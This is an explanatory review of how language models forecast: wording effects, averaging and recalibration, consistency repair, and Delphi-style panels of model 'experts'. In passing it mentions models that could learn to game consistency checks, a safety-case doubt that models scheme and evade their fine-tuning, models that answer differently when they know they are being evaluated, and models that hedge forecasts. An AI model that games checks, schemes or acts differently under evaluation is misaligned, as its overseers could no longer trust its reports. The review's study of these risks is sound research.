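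People and models both respond strongly to the form of the answer: the scale, the labels, the number of options and the choice between dates and probabilities. Both also tend to give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole. The image models in Noh and colleagues' study gave a merged option less probability than the total for its parts, as Tversky and Koehler's students did with natural causes of death.

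Other effects look specific to models. Unpacking "not X" into "Y or Z" lowered the probability in both systems tested in *Beyond Calibration*, whereas it usually raises people's estimates. Small surface changes to a prompt also seem to matter more to models. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues in which commercial models responded to changes in survey questions that hardly affected people. A user therefore can't predict which wordings will mislead a model from which ones would mislead a person.

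### Are experts and superforecasters less susceptible?

Expertise seems to reduce the effects of wording more than those of format. Pavlova cites a study in which different wordings of the inflation question produced no systematic bias among firms in New Zealand, although wording does affect consumers in several countries. Another study in her review found that firms' forecasts were more or less consistent depending on whether they gave a single figure or a distribution first. Even AI researchers' median timeline for their own field differed by a factor of two depending on whether they were asked for years or probabilities.

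The best evidence on superforecasters concerns scope. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment that asked some forecasters whether the Syrian government would fall within three months and others whether it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. If the risk is constant over time, a 15% chance over three months becomes 28% over six, so the superforecasters came close. The ordinary forecasters' 40% should have become 64%.

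Nobody has repeated the extinction survey's switch from percentages to odds with superforecasters or experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected both groups to shift less than the public, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Their estimates could still change a lot. If asking for odds cut the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction caused by AI by a factor of 1,000, compared with 600,000 for the public, it would fall to about 1 in 260,000.

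Karger suggests testing the forms on risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, where researchers can see which forms give more accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested some forms do better than others for rare events, though Karger was not yet sure the finding would hold up.

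## Can averaging, consistency repair or recalibration remove the effect?

An analyst who can't find a neutral wording can still try to correct the forecasts afterwards, most simply by averaging several answers.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose each answer misses the true chance by an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two answers have correlation r. The mean of n answers then has an error variance of

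s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If a single answer has a typical error of s = 10 points and the correlation between errors is r = 0.6, averaging five answers gives a variance of 100 × (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 68, so the typical error falls from 10 points to 8.2. If the errors were independent, it would fall to 4.5. Averaging more answers can't bring the typical error below √60, or about 7.7 points, because the error that all the answers share doesn't cancel.

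How much they share depends on what the analyst varies. The invented OpenAI example had sampling noise of 4 points and a wording effect of 4.3 points. Suppose the model also makes an error of 8.1 points on this question under any wording, perhaps because it missed a piece of news. Together these give s = 10. Suppose also that all models share half of that last error's variance.

| Source of the five answers | Correlation r | Typical error of the mean | Part due to wording |
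|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, run five times | 0.84 | 9.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Five paraphrases, one model | 0.65 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Five models, a different paraphrase for each | 0.33 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

Averaging repeated runs of one prompt does not reduce the framing effect. Averaging five paraphrases takes the same number of model calls and cuts the effect by more than half, although the expected Brier score improves by only 0.0015. But paraphrasing cancels only the accidental shifts that differ between wordings. If all five paraphrases ask whether OpenAI *will* file, every answer is still shifted towards Yes.

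People show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reviews studies which found that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, but that it helps more if the person is asked to reconsider from a different premise.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures for repeated runs. It describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several copies of a model search the news and forecast independently. On one set of ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the noise variance from the expected score, so this gain implies that the noise in each run has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Adding more runs,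 however many, could improve the score by less than 0.0005.

Taking the mean of the ten forecasts worked better than having a model combine them. A model that picked the best forecast scored 0.1191 (lower is better), and a model that read all ten and wrote its own estimate scored 0.1168, because it gave outlying opinions too much weight. Alur and colleagues did better, scoring 0.1125, with a supervisor model that ran new searches on the points where the forecasts disagreed and replaced the mean only when it was highly confident.

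### How much do different models' errors overlap?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions without giving them any news. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

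That figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew the true chance of every event would still have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had made a mistake. A fair comparison would include human errors on the same questions.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) scored models as right or wrong on factual questions, whose answers don't depend on chance. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B had an error correlation of 0.70. Rearranging the variance formula shows that n forecasters with error correlation r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so the ten copies are worth 1.4. Across four small models from different developers, the correlation was 0.40, so ten such forecasters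 would be worth 2.2.

The study traced much of the overlap to preference optimisation, a training stage that pushes a model towards answers that raters prefer. In Tulu 3, an open model with released versions from before and after this stage, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. The questions target popular misconceptions, which models may all have picked up from similar text, so the correlations could be lower on forecasts.

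Begin and colleagues also tried to make copies of one model disagree more. Very random sampling cut the correlation between copies to 0.21 but lowered accuracy from about 70% to 62%. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without lowering accuracy. So personas that don't improve a single forecast may still help when forecasts are averaged.

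In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) scored 101 ways of dividing five answers among five models, using 113 forecasting questions from Metaculus. The best combination took two answers from a version of gpt-oss-120b that their company, Mantic, had trained to forecast, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but the best combination without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best combination on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the 1.7-point difference may be partly luck.

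Weights learned from past questions can improve on a plain mean, but the evidence is thin. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on questions from the prediction market Manifold, again without news. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time (0.25). A logistic regression with weights learned from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models with unusual errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) and hardly any extra weight to accurate ones (−0.08).

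Douven concludes that the gain comes from combining models that make different mistakes. A simpler explanation is that the weights pulled the forecasts back towards 50%. A formula that used only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts, which can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, scored 0.243. The study is more convincing on the effect of remembered outcomes. The mean of the five small local models scored 36% worse than that of the ten commercial ones on the first set of questions, but only 9% worse on the 94 clean ones. Before weighting models by past performance, it is therefore important to check that the questions were new to the models.

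### Asking for the event and its negation

Averaging can also target a model's lean towards Yes. The analyst asks for the probability p that the event happens and, in a separate chat, the probability q that it doesn't, then averages p with 1 − q. The lean cancels because it raises p and lowers 1 − q by the same amount. If a model gives 26% to OpenAI filing on time and 82% to the deadline passing without a filing, the combined forecast is the average of 26% and 18%, which is 22%.

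The method works equally well on the opposite bias, towards low probabilities. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from the company's internal prediction market. The model gave low probabilities both to events and to their reversals, so the pairs added up to well under 100%. Most of the questions resolved No, so its low probabilities had made it look more skilful than it was.

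Averaging doesn't remove a mistaken belief about the world, such as undue optimism about share prices, because the belief affects both answers consistently. The three models in Spiro's test overestimated the probability of Yes by 7 to 14 points on average, but he asked each question in one direction only, so the cause could be either a bias towards answering Yes or a belief that the events were more likely than they were. Averaging doesn't remove hedging either, because a model that pulls every forecast towards 50% does so for both questions.

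Averaging the model's forecast for an event with the probability implied by its forecast for the negation should mostly cancel the effect of an arbitrary number in the prompt. Suppose the model would say 30% without an anchor, but sees the number 80 and moves a fifth of the way towards it, to 40%. For the negation it moves from 70% to 72%, which implies 28% for the event. The average is 34%, so the error falls from 10 points to 4. The remaining error is a pull towards 50% that would be the same for any anchor. Averaging wouldn't remove the effect of a market price, because a model that understands the price would convert it for the negated question, and both forecasts would be pulled towards the same probability for the event.

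The averaged forecast can also be worse than the direct one. The formula for mixing a model's forecast with a market price applies here with equal weights. If the two answers typically differ by 10 points, averaging helps only if the Brier score for the negated question is less than 0.005 higher than the score for the direct question. Models that often misread "not" may exceed that limit.

### ArbitrageForecaster

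Paleka and colleagues extended this idea to other consistency rules. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, writes the related questions for a chosen rule, and gets a forecast for each from an ordinary model. It then returns the price that a trader would set to exploit the contradictions. If the model gives a question probability p and its negation probability q, that price is the average of p and 1 − q on the log-odds scale. The repair can be repeated by applying it to the repaired forecaster.

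Repeating the repair matters because one round doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, one round changes the first two forecasts to about 55% and 65%, which are still about 10 points apart.

The researchers ran up to four rounds on GPT-4o-mini, using questions generated from news articles. The table shows the share of checks that failed after four rounds.

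| Rule used for the repair | Negation | Paraphrase | "A and B" | Conditional | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 20% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 65% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 12% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 39% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 5% | 87% | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of its own rule but didn't reliably reduce violations of the others. Enforcing the negation rule, that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%, more than tripled violations of the rule for "A and B". For example, a model may give 30% each to A and B, 10% to "A and B", and 30% to "not both". The last two add up to only 40%, so the repair raises "A and B" to about 34%, which is more than either part.

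Accuracy didn't reliably improve either. The paraphrase repair improved the Brier score by 0.010, which is consistent with the ordinary gain from averaging. Every repair that included negation made the score worse because it mixed in poorer forecasts. By the same mixing formula, the answers to the negated questions must have scored about 0.22 or worse, compared with 0.185 for the direct questions.

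Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A constant forecast of 50%, for example, passes the negation and paraphrase checks. The rules restrict how forecasts relate to one another but add no information about the world. Repair is also expensive. Paleka and colleagues estimated that applying all ten rules takes 49 model calls per question, and that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with a small model.

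### Pushing hedged forecasts outwards

Recalibration changes a finished forecast by a fixed formula. The most common version for language models multiplies the log-odds by a constant a, which turns a forecast p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

A value of a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 pulls them toward it. Alur and colleagues took their value, √3 (about 1.73), from earlier theoretical work, because fitting it to their own questions would have made the results look better than they should. This value turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%.

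This improved the ten-run mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the 0.0042 from averaging. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions. The same treatment also improved their score, with a best value of 1.72 for *a*, but the AI system still scored better. Alur and colleagues also give 0.1076 as the score of the complete system, including the supervisor, so it is unclear how much the supervisor contributed after recalibration.

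One reason a might need to exceed 1 is that models may hedge, which the researchers attribute to training on human feedback. In one of their examples, a model estimated a more than 99% chance that a swimming record would survive the week, then lowered its forecast to 97% for safety. In their other, weaker example, the model gave a bond index a 60% chance of rising over a month, citing a historical rate of 61%. The index rose, but that doesn't show that 60% was too low.

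The second reason is that forecasters may hold different evidence, which an average ignores. If two independent pieces of evidence would each justify moving from 50% to 70%, together they justify about 84%, but two forecasters who each know one piece still average 70%. Asking one model several paraphrases of a question adds no evidence, so only the first reason applies in that case.

Some forecasts should be pulled towards 50% instead. The models in Douven's test had no news and were badly overconfident, so pushing their forecasts outwards would have made them worse. Even for Alur and colleagues, values fitted to an older set of questions gave a score of 0.1104 and achieved less than two thirds of the gain from √3. A second constant can correct a lean towards Yes by multiplying all the odds by the same factor. For example, a factor of 2/3 lowers 50% to 40%. This will overcorrect if the new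 questions resolve Yes more often than those used to set the factor.

Recalibration does not make two wordings agree. With a = √3, it widens gaps between forecasts in the range of about 24% to 76% and narrows them outside that range. Forecasts of 45% and 55%, for example, become 41% and 59%, so a ten-point gap grows to 17 points. An analyst should therefore average over wordings before recalibrating. Recalibration also changes decisions near a threshold. For the foundation that funds projects with at least a one-in-ten chance, 7% becomes 1% and 12% becomes 3%, so it would reject the proposal under either wording. A project would need a raw forecast of about 22% to pass.

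### Training on resolved questions

All of these corrections leave the model unchanged. An alternative is to train it on questions with known outcomes. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from Polymarket. The model searched for news and forecast each event as of several dates, and each forecast earned a reward based on its Brier score. On new events with several possible outcomes, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Training also lowered the score on a second benchmark from 0.612 to 0.528.

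Ye and colleagues attribute a forecaster's shortfall to evidence it failed to find and to the gap between its stated probability and the one its evidence supports. A framing effect is an error of the second kind. Their experiments reduced both errors, but a better average score doesn't show that the model reacts less to wording. In *FinForesight*, for example, rewording many of the predictions hardly changed the average score.

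The reward for becoming less sensitive to wording is also small compared with the noise from outcomes. Wording effects of the size in the OpenAI example add about 0.0019 to the expected Brier score, whereas a single 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, examined this kind of noise by training a small model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version he randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, so that an answer of 30 became 100 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. In one run the model learned almost as well as it did with the true answers, but in another it did little better than a model that received no useful feedback.

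Levy then used market prices in place of outcomes. After training on 512 Polymarket questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices more closely than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. Closer agreement with the market can't show that the small model would have predicted the events better.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), still lists sensitivity to small changes in the input among the evidence against these systems. A direct test of whether training helps would give a model the same paraphrases before and after training and compare the spread of its forecasts. Training could also target the problem by presenting each event in several wordings, since the outcome, and therefore the best forecast, is the same for all of them. Paleka and colleagues suggest rewarding consistency, but warn that a model could learn to game the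 checks. They propose using a second model to search for the checks the first is most likely to fail.

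## Do Delphi and IDEA protocols work when the panellists are language models?

Averaging forecasts can't remove an error they all share. Human expert panels try to find such errors by exchanging reasons and revising their estimates, and several research groups now run the same procedures with language models instead.

### How a Delphi panel works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid the weaknesses of ordinary meetings. A facilitator sends the same briefing and question to several experts, who each return an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle or a fixed number of rounds is complete. The result is the mean or median of the final estimates.

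| Step | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Experts answer alone before they see anything | The first number anyone mentions anchors the rest |
| The summary hides who gave which answer | Junior experts defer to senior ones, and people defend positions they took in public |
| The summary includes reasons | Experts learn that others disagree but can't judge whether to move |
| Experts revise in private, over several rounds | Evidence that one expert knows never reaches the others |
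| A formula combines the final answers | The group presses its members into a consensus that few of them believe |

None of these steps guards against a badly worded question, because every expert receives the same one.

In a Delphi panel, revision improves the mean only if the less accurate experts move more than the more accurate ones. Suppose the true value is 15 and three experts say 10, 20 and 60, a mean of 30. If each moves halfway to the mean, their answers become 20, 25 and 45, and the mean is still 30. If only the third expert moves halfway, the mean falls to 25.

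Delphi seems to help when the panellists are people. In the experiments Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in 1999, Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of independent estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and they warned that laboratory versions differed from real panels in the members' expertise and in the feedback they received.

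Later work shows how the method can fail. When Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let people see one another's estimates, the estimates converged without the group becoming more accurate. Fergus Bolger and colleagues (2011) found that panellists who changed their minds were influenced most by the majority view, whether or not they saw reasons.

### IDEA, its four-step question, and SHELF

The IDEA protocol is a Delphi variant with one discussion. Experts first investigate the question and make their estimates alone. They then discuss their answers and estimate again in private, and the analyst aggregates the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, and the experts needn't agree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate how much language models help cybercriminals,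 and add superforecasters who probe the experts' reasoning. A single risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work.

Under IDEA, experts give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale the intervals before comparing them. For example, an expert might give limits of 10% and 40%, a best guess of 20%, and 60% confidence. To get a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/60, which gives 5% to 50%.

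The fourth number is meant to reduce overconfidence. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the format on experts in ecology and epidemiology. After rescaling, the experts' 80% intervals contained the truth about 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but much less so than the models in Hobor and colleagues' test, whose 95% intervals contained the truth 9 to 44% of the time.

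Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the full IDEA protocol on 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages almost always beat individual members' estimates, and estimates made after discussion were more accurate and better calibrated than those made before it. Every group held a discussion, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from simply thinking again.

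The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on a facilitated meeting instead. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that the experts train on a practice problem, give individual judgements, and then look for one distribution that the group can accept. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Experts can also draw a distribution by placing chips in bins, which *Had enough of experts?* (2024) calls the roulette method.

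### A human panel that split in two

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran IDEA with cybersecurity experts in a two-hour online workshop. The experts saw five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest exercise a language model could solve, and estimated the chance that criminals using that model would create working malware. The organisers told them the chance without a model was 25%. The experts had seven and a half minutes to estimate alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

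They worked in two groups. On the fourth exercise, three experts in Group A moved from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60%. Two experts in Group B moved from 35% and 32% to 33% each. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 points to 25. Group A had settled on the argument that a capable model would help many criminals a great deal because they lack technical skill, while Group B had concluded that neat exercises are a poor guide to messy, real malware development.

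Either group alone would have appeared to have reached a well-founded agreement. The workshop's question was also open to different readings. The organisers dropped two experts who had misread it, and others asked what level of defence to assume and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. Some participants also felt a pull to raise their estimate with each exercise, since the exercises came in order of difficulty.

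### Scalable Delphi and its benchmark test

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use language models in every role. One model plays five experts, each with a persona that specifies a job, a background and a way of analysing problems. The cybersecurity panel has a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale. Another model call plays the mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of disagreement. The five then confirm or revise their answers. A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz spent about $180 in total on the model panels they ran to replicate human studies.

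The study's main result comes from questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores, each giving the share of tasks an AI agent solved. They hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing score. The table gives the correlation between estimates and true scores, and the average error in percentage points.

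| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, error 5.7 | 0.95, error 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, error 4.5 | 0.98, error 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, error 5.6 | 0.93, error 4.9 | 16.7 |

The models weren't just repeating published scores. When asked for the Cybench scores with no other information, GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4. The test also included three open models, two of which matched the commercial ones.

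The test used a single round, with no mediator and no revision, so it supports averaging five answers from a well-briefed model but doesn't test the Delphi procedure. The correlation on BountyBench also makes the panels look better than they are, because the benchmark covers finding, exploiting and patching flaws, and the agents' scores differ greatly between the three. Guessing the average for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79, and within a single type the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

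Most of the accuracy came from knowing which agents were being compared. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation dropped to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative correlations can arise because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess low when the hidden score is high.

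The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompt did not ask the panellists how confident they were in their ranges, as IDEA's fourth question does, so there is no exact figure to compare these rates with.

### Three expert panels, repeated with models

Lorenz and Fritz then ran the full procedure, with a mediator and two rounds, on questions that human panels had already answered. The correct answers are unknown, so the comparison can show agreement with people but not accuracy.

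On the malware question, GPT-5.1's panel was on average 5.0 points from Group A and Claude Opus 4.1's was 12.8 points away, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. Agreement with Group A is weak evidence, since each human group had only two to four members on any exercise and GPT-5.1 could hardly have matched both. Every panel also started from the same 25% baseline. The models differed most from people on the Unbreakable exercise, where they gave 51 to 61% and the humans 30 to 39%. Some human experts thought the fastest team's time overstated the exercise's difficulty, and the models may have taken that time at face value.

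The ransomware replication covered ten quantities from a companion study to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper. The models' estimates were close to those of the nine human experts for probabilities but not for counts. For the number of criminal groups using the most capable AI model, where the baseline was 10, the final medians were 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1. Both models listed the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different estimates.

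The most useful case concerned the size of ransoms. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks, which, read literally, includes victims who pay nothing. The experts' worksheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, so the starting point under that reading is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The human experts had instead estimated the average ransom when somebody pays. The table shows each persona's first-round estimate, in thousands of dollars, for the least capable AI model, before and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to say that the ransom was conditional on payment.

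| Persona | GPT-5.1, original | GPT-5.1, reworded | Opus 4.1, original | Opus 4.1, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive security specialist | 560 | 550 | 575 | 565 |
| Malware reverse engineer | 180 | 575 | 175 | 575 |
| AI security researcher | 180 | 550 | 180 | 580 |
| Threat intelligence analyst | 171 | 575 | 170 | 575 |
| Compliance officer | 180 | 575 | 170 | 560 |

The human median was 550. The new wording closed almost all of the gap for GPT-5.1, which ended within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Claude Opus 4.1 started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times the human figure for the most capable AI model. This wasn't a framing effect in the strict sense, because the two wordings ask for different quantities. The apparent disagreement about ransoms came from different interpretations of the question.

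Delphi's feedback made the problem worse. In the Opus panel, only the defensive security specialist had read the question as the human experts did. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was notably higher. The specialist then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, saying it had been "an outlier on the high side". The GPT-5.1 specialist held its position and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. The same persona was the exception in both panels, which may mean that personas can affect how a model reads a question, though the match would happen by luck one time in five.

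Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. Claude Opus 4.1's published rationales never mentioned the $165,000. An analyst who read only the mediator's summaries would probably have missed the ambiguity.

The third replication used a 2019 panel of 22 ice-sheet experts, 14 of whom returned usable answers. They estimated how much melting ice would add to sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The study came out before the models were trained, so they may have seen its results.

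Lorenz and Fritz also reran the GPT-5.1 panel with newer measurements in the briefing. These showed that since 2018 the ice sheets had added only about 0.4 mm to sea level beyond the earlier trend, which is within measurement error. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28%, including those for 2300. The lack of acceleration is relevant evidence, but nobody can yet judge whether the models lowered their forecasts by the right amount.

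Across the three studies, model forecasts were closest to human forecasts near the baselines that everyone had seen, and the two diverged on long extrapolations. Some of the agreement may therefore come from anchoring on the same baselines.

### Changing the persona and changing the model

Personas are supposed to give a model panel the variety that a human panel gets from different careers. In the ransomware replication, Lorenz and Fritz compared the effect of personas with the effect of the underlying model.

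| | First round | After the mediator's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points apart | 0.5 points apart |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points apart | 4.4 points apart |

The choice of model mattered twice as much as the persona at the start and nearly nine times as much at the end. The mediator removed most of the disagreement within each panel, but it could not bring the forecasts of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 closer together because each panel saw only its own summary. On the malware question, replacing all five specialists with identical superforecaster personas moved the panel's average by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

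Human panels converge too, but less. On one measure of how far panellists' estimates differed, the human experts went from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.49 to 0.19, and GPT-5.1 from 0.10 to 0.08. The humans kept three quarters of their disagreement and Claude Opus 4.1 kept less than half, although Lorenz and Fritz describe these drops as similar. GPT-5.1's five experts had little disagreement to reduce, since they started with a seventh of the humans'. About half of the models' rationales referred to the panel's mean or other feedback, compared with 0.6% of the humans'. The count includes first-round rationales, written before any feedback on that question, so the share must be close to 100% in the second round.

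*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) offers a way to think about this. In its model, two forces act on each agent in every round: a pull towards the other agents' answers and a pull towards the agent's own prior belief, which never appears in the discussion. In the simple case where every agent sees the whole panel, an agent at x moves to

x − α(x − m) − β(x − b),

where m is the panel's mean, b is the hidden prior, and α and β are the strengths of the two pulls. The first pull cancels out when the agents are averaged, so it shrinks the disagreement without moving the mean. If all the agents run on the same model and share the same b, the mean moves a fraction β of the way to b in each round. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, one round removes 80% of the disagreement, about as much as the mediator did, while the mean moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the model believed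 beforehand. If b reflects a misreading of the question, the panel will agree on the misreading.

### Other panels of models

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a larger panel, in which GPT-4o-mini played 50 experts in 40 roles, with very random sampling to encourage variety. The panel estimated the probability that various doubts about a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, were justified. After each round the program shared the answers and their average. It stopped once the standard deviation fell below 10 points, or after five rounds. Experts whose answers changed least between rounds got the most weight, whether or not they were right.

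On 100 resolved Metaculus questions, the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus community. Its forecasts were also less extreme, which can improve calibration without improving accuracy. The test didn't compare the final round with the first, so it can't show what the later rounds contributed. The panel was more likely to be wrong on questions where the experts disagreed more, although this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

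For the safety case, the panel gave seven of eight doubts a probability between 62% and 73%, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues take the small spread as a sign of consistency, but the program was built to continue until the spread was small. The wording of the doubts is a more serious problem. Several took the form "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed", with no deadline or threshold, and a statement that something "may" happen is hard to deny. All 50 experts saw the same wording, so feedback could not correct for it.

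Small shifts matter here because the probabilities multiply. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a claim resting on seven independent components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence drops to 70%.

The exception among the eight doubts was the possibility that models scheme and get around their fine-tuning, which the panel put at 19%. That estimate may be sensible, but it comes from a language model judging language models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, calls this circularity a significant concern and adds that more capable models may give biased answers when they know their estimates are part of an evaluation. It recommends keeping human experts involved, partly because policymakers may not accept estimates from models alone.

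Murray and colleagues' methodology paper also includes a simulated panel of five detailed cybersecurity personas. The personas never see one another's answers, so the panel has no Delphi rounds and its result is an average. That result agreed closely with one of the two human malware groups. On a full risk model, the panel's estimates of the help from AI that solves all of Cybench were much lower than the human experts' estimates, the opposite of Claude Opus 4.1's tendency in Scalable Delphi.

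In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as both organiser and experts to explore the future of generative AI. In each of five rounds, the organiser wrote new questions based on the average answers. Human facilitators often pursue the questions on which experts disagree most, but this organiser did not. The results are themes, such as geopolitical tension and regulation, so they can't be scored. Bertolotti and Mari argue that the bandwagon effect is negligible in such a panel because the models don't differ in strength of personality.

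### Do models give in to the majority?

Experiments on groups of models contradict that argument. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents, all running on the same small open model, discuss contested topics for ten rounds. Each agent had a role and an assigned starting opinion. For comparison, the same agents also went through the ten rounds alone, each seeing only its own earlier writing.

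The groups ended with less variety of opinion than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. The agents didn't settle on a middle position, and in 53 runs every agent that took a position ended on the same side. Three sets of prompts designed to protect minority views mostly just delayed this loss of variety by about one round. One set hid names, merged near-identical arguments, and accepted a change of opinion only if the agent made the same change when the arguments were shown in the opposite order.

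The solo agents lost 44% of their variety with nobody to conform to, so merely asking a model to reconsider its own text pulls its answers together. Scalable Delphi had no solo comparison, so some of the convergence after the mediator's feedback may have come from reconsideration alone. The solo agents' topics were matters of opinion with no right answer, and larger models may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites forum simulations in which smaller models conformed more and models trained for reasoning resisted better. It also cites an experiment in which 100 agents rated a film one after another and anchored on the average of the earlier ratings, the kind of number a Delphi summary contains.

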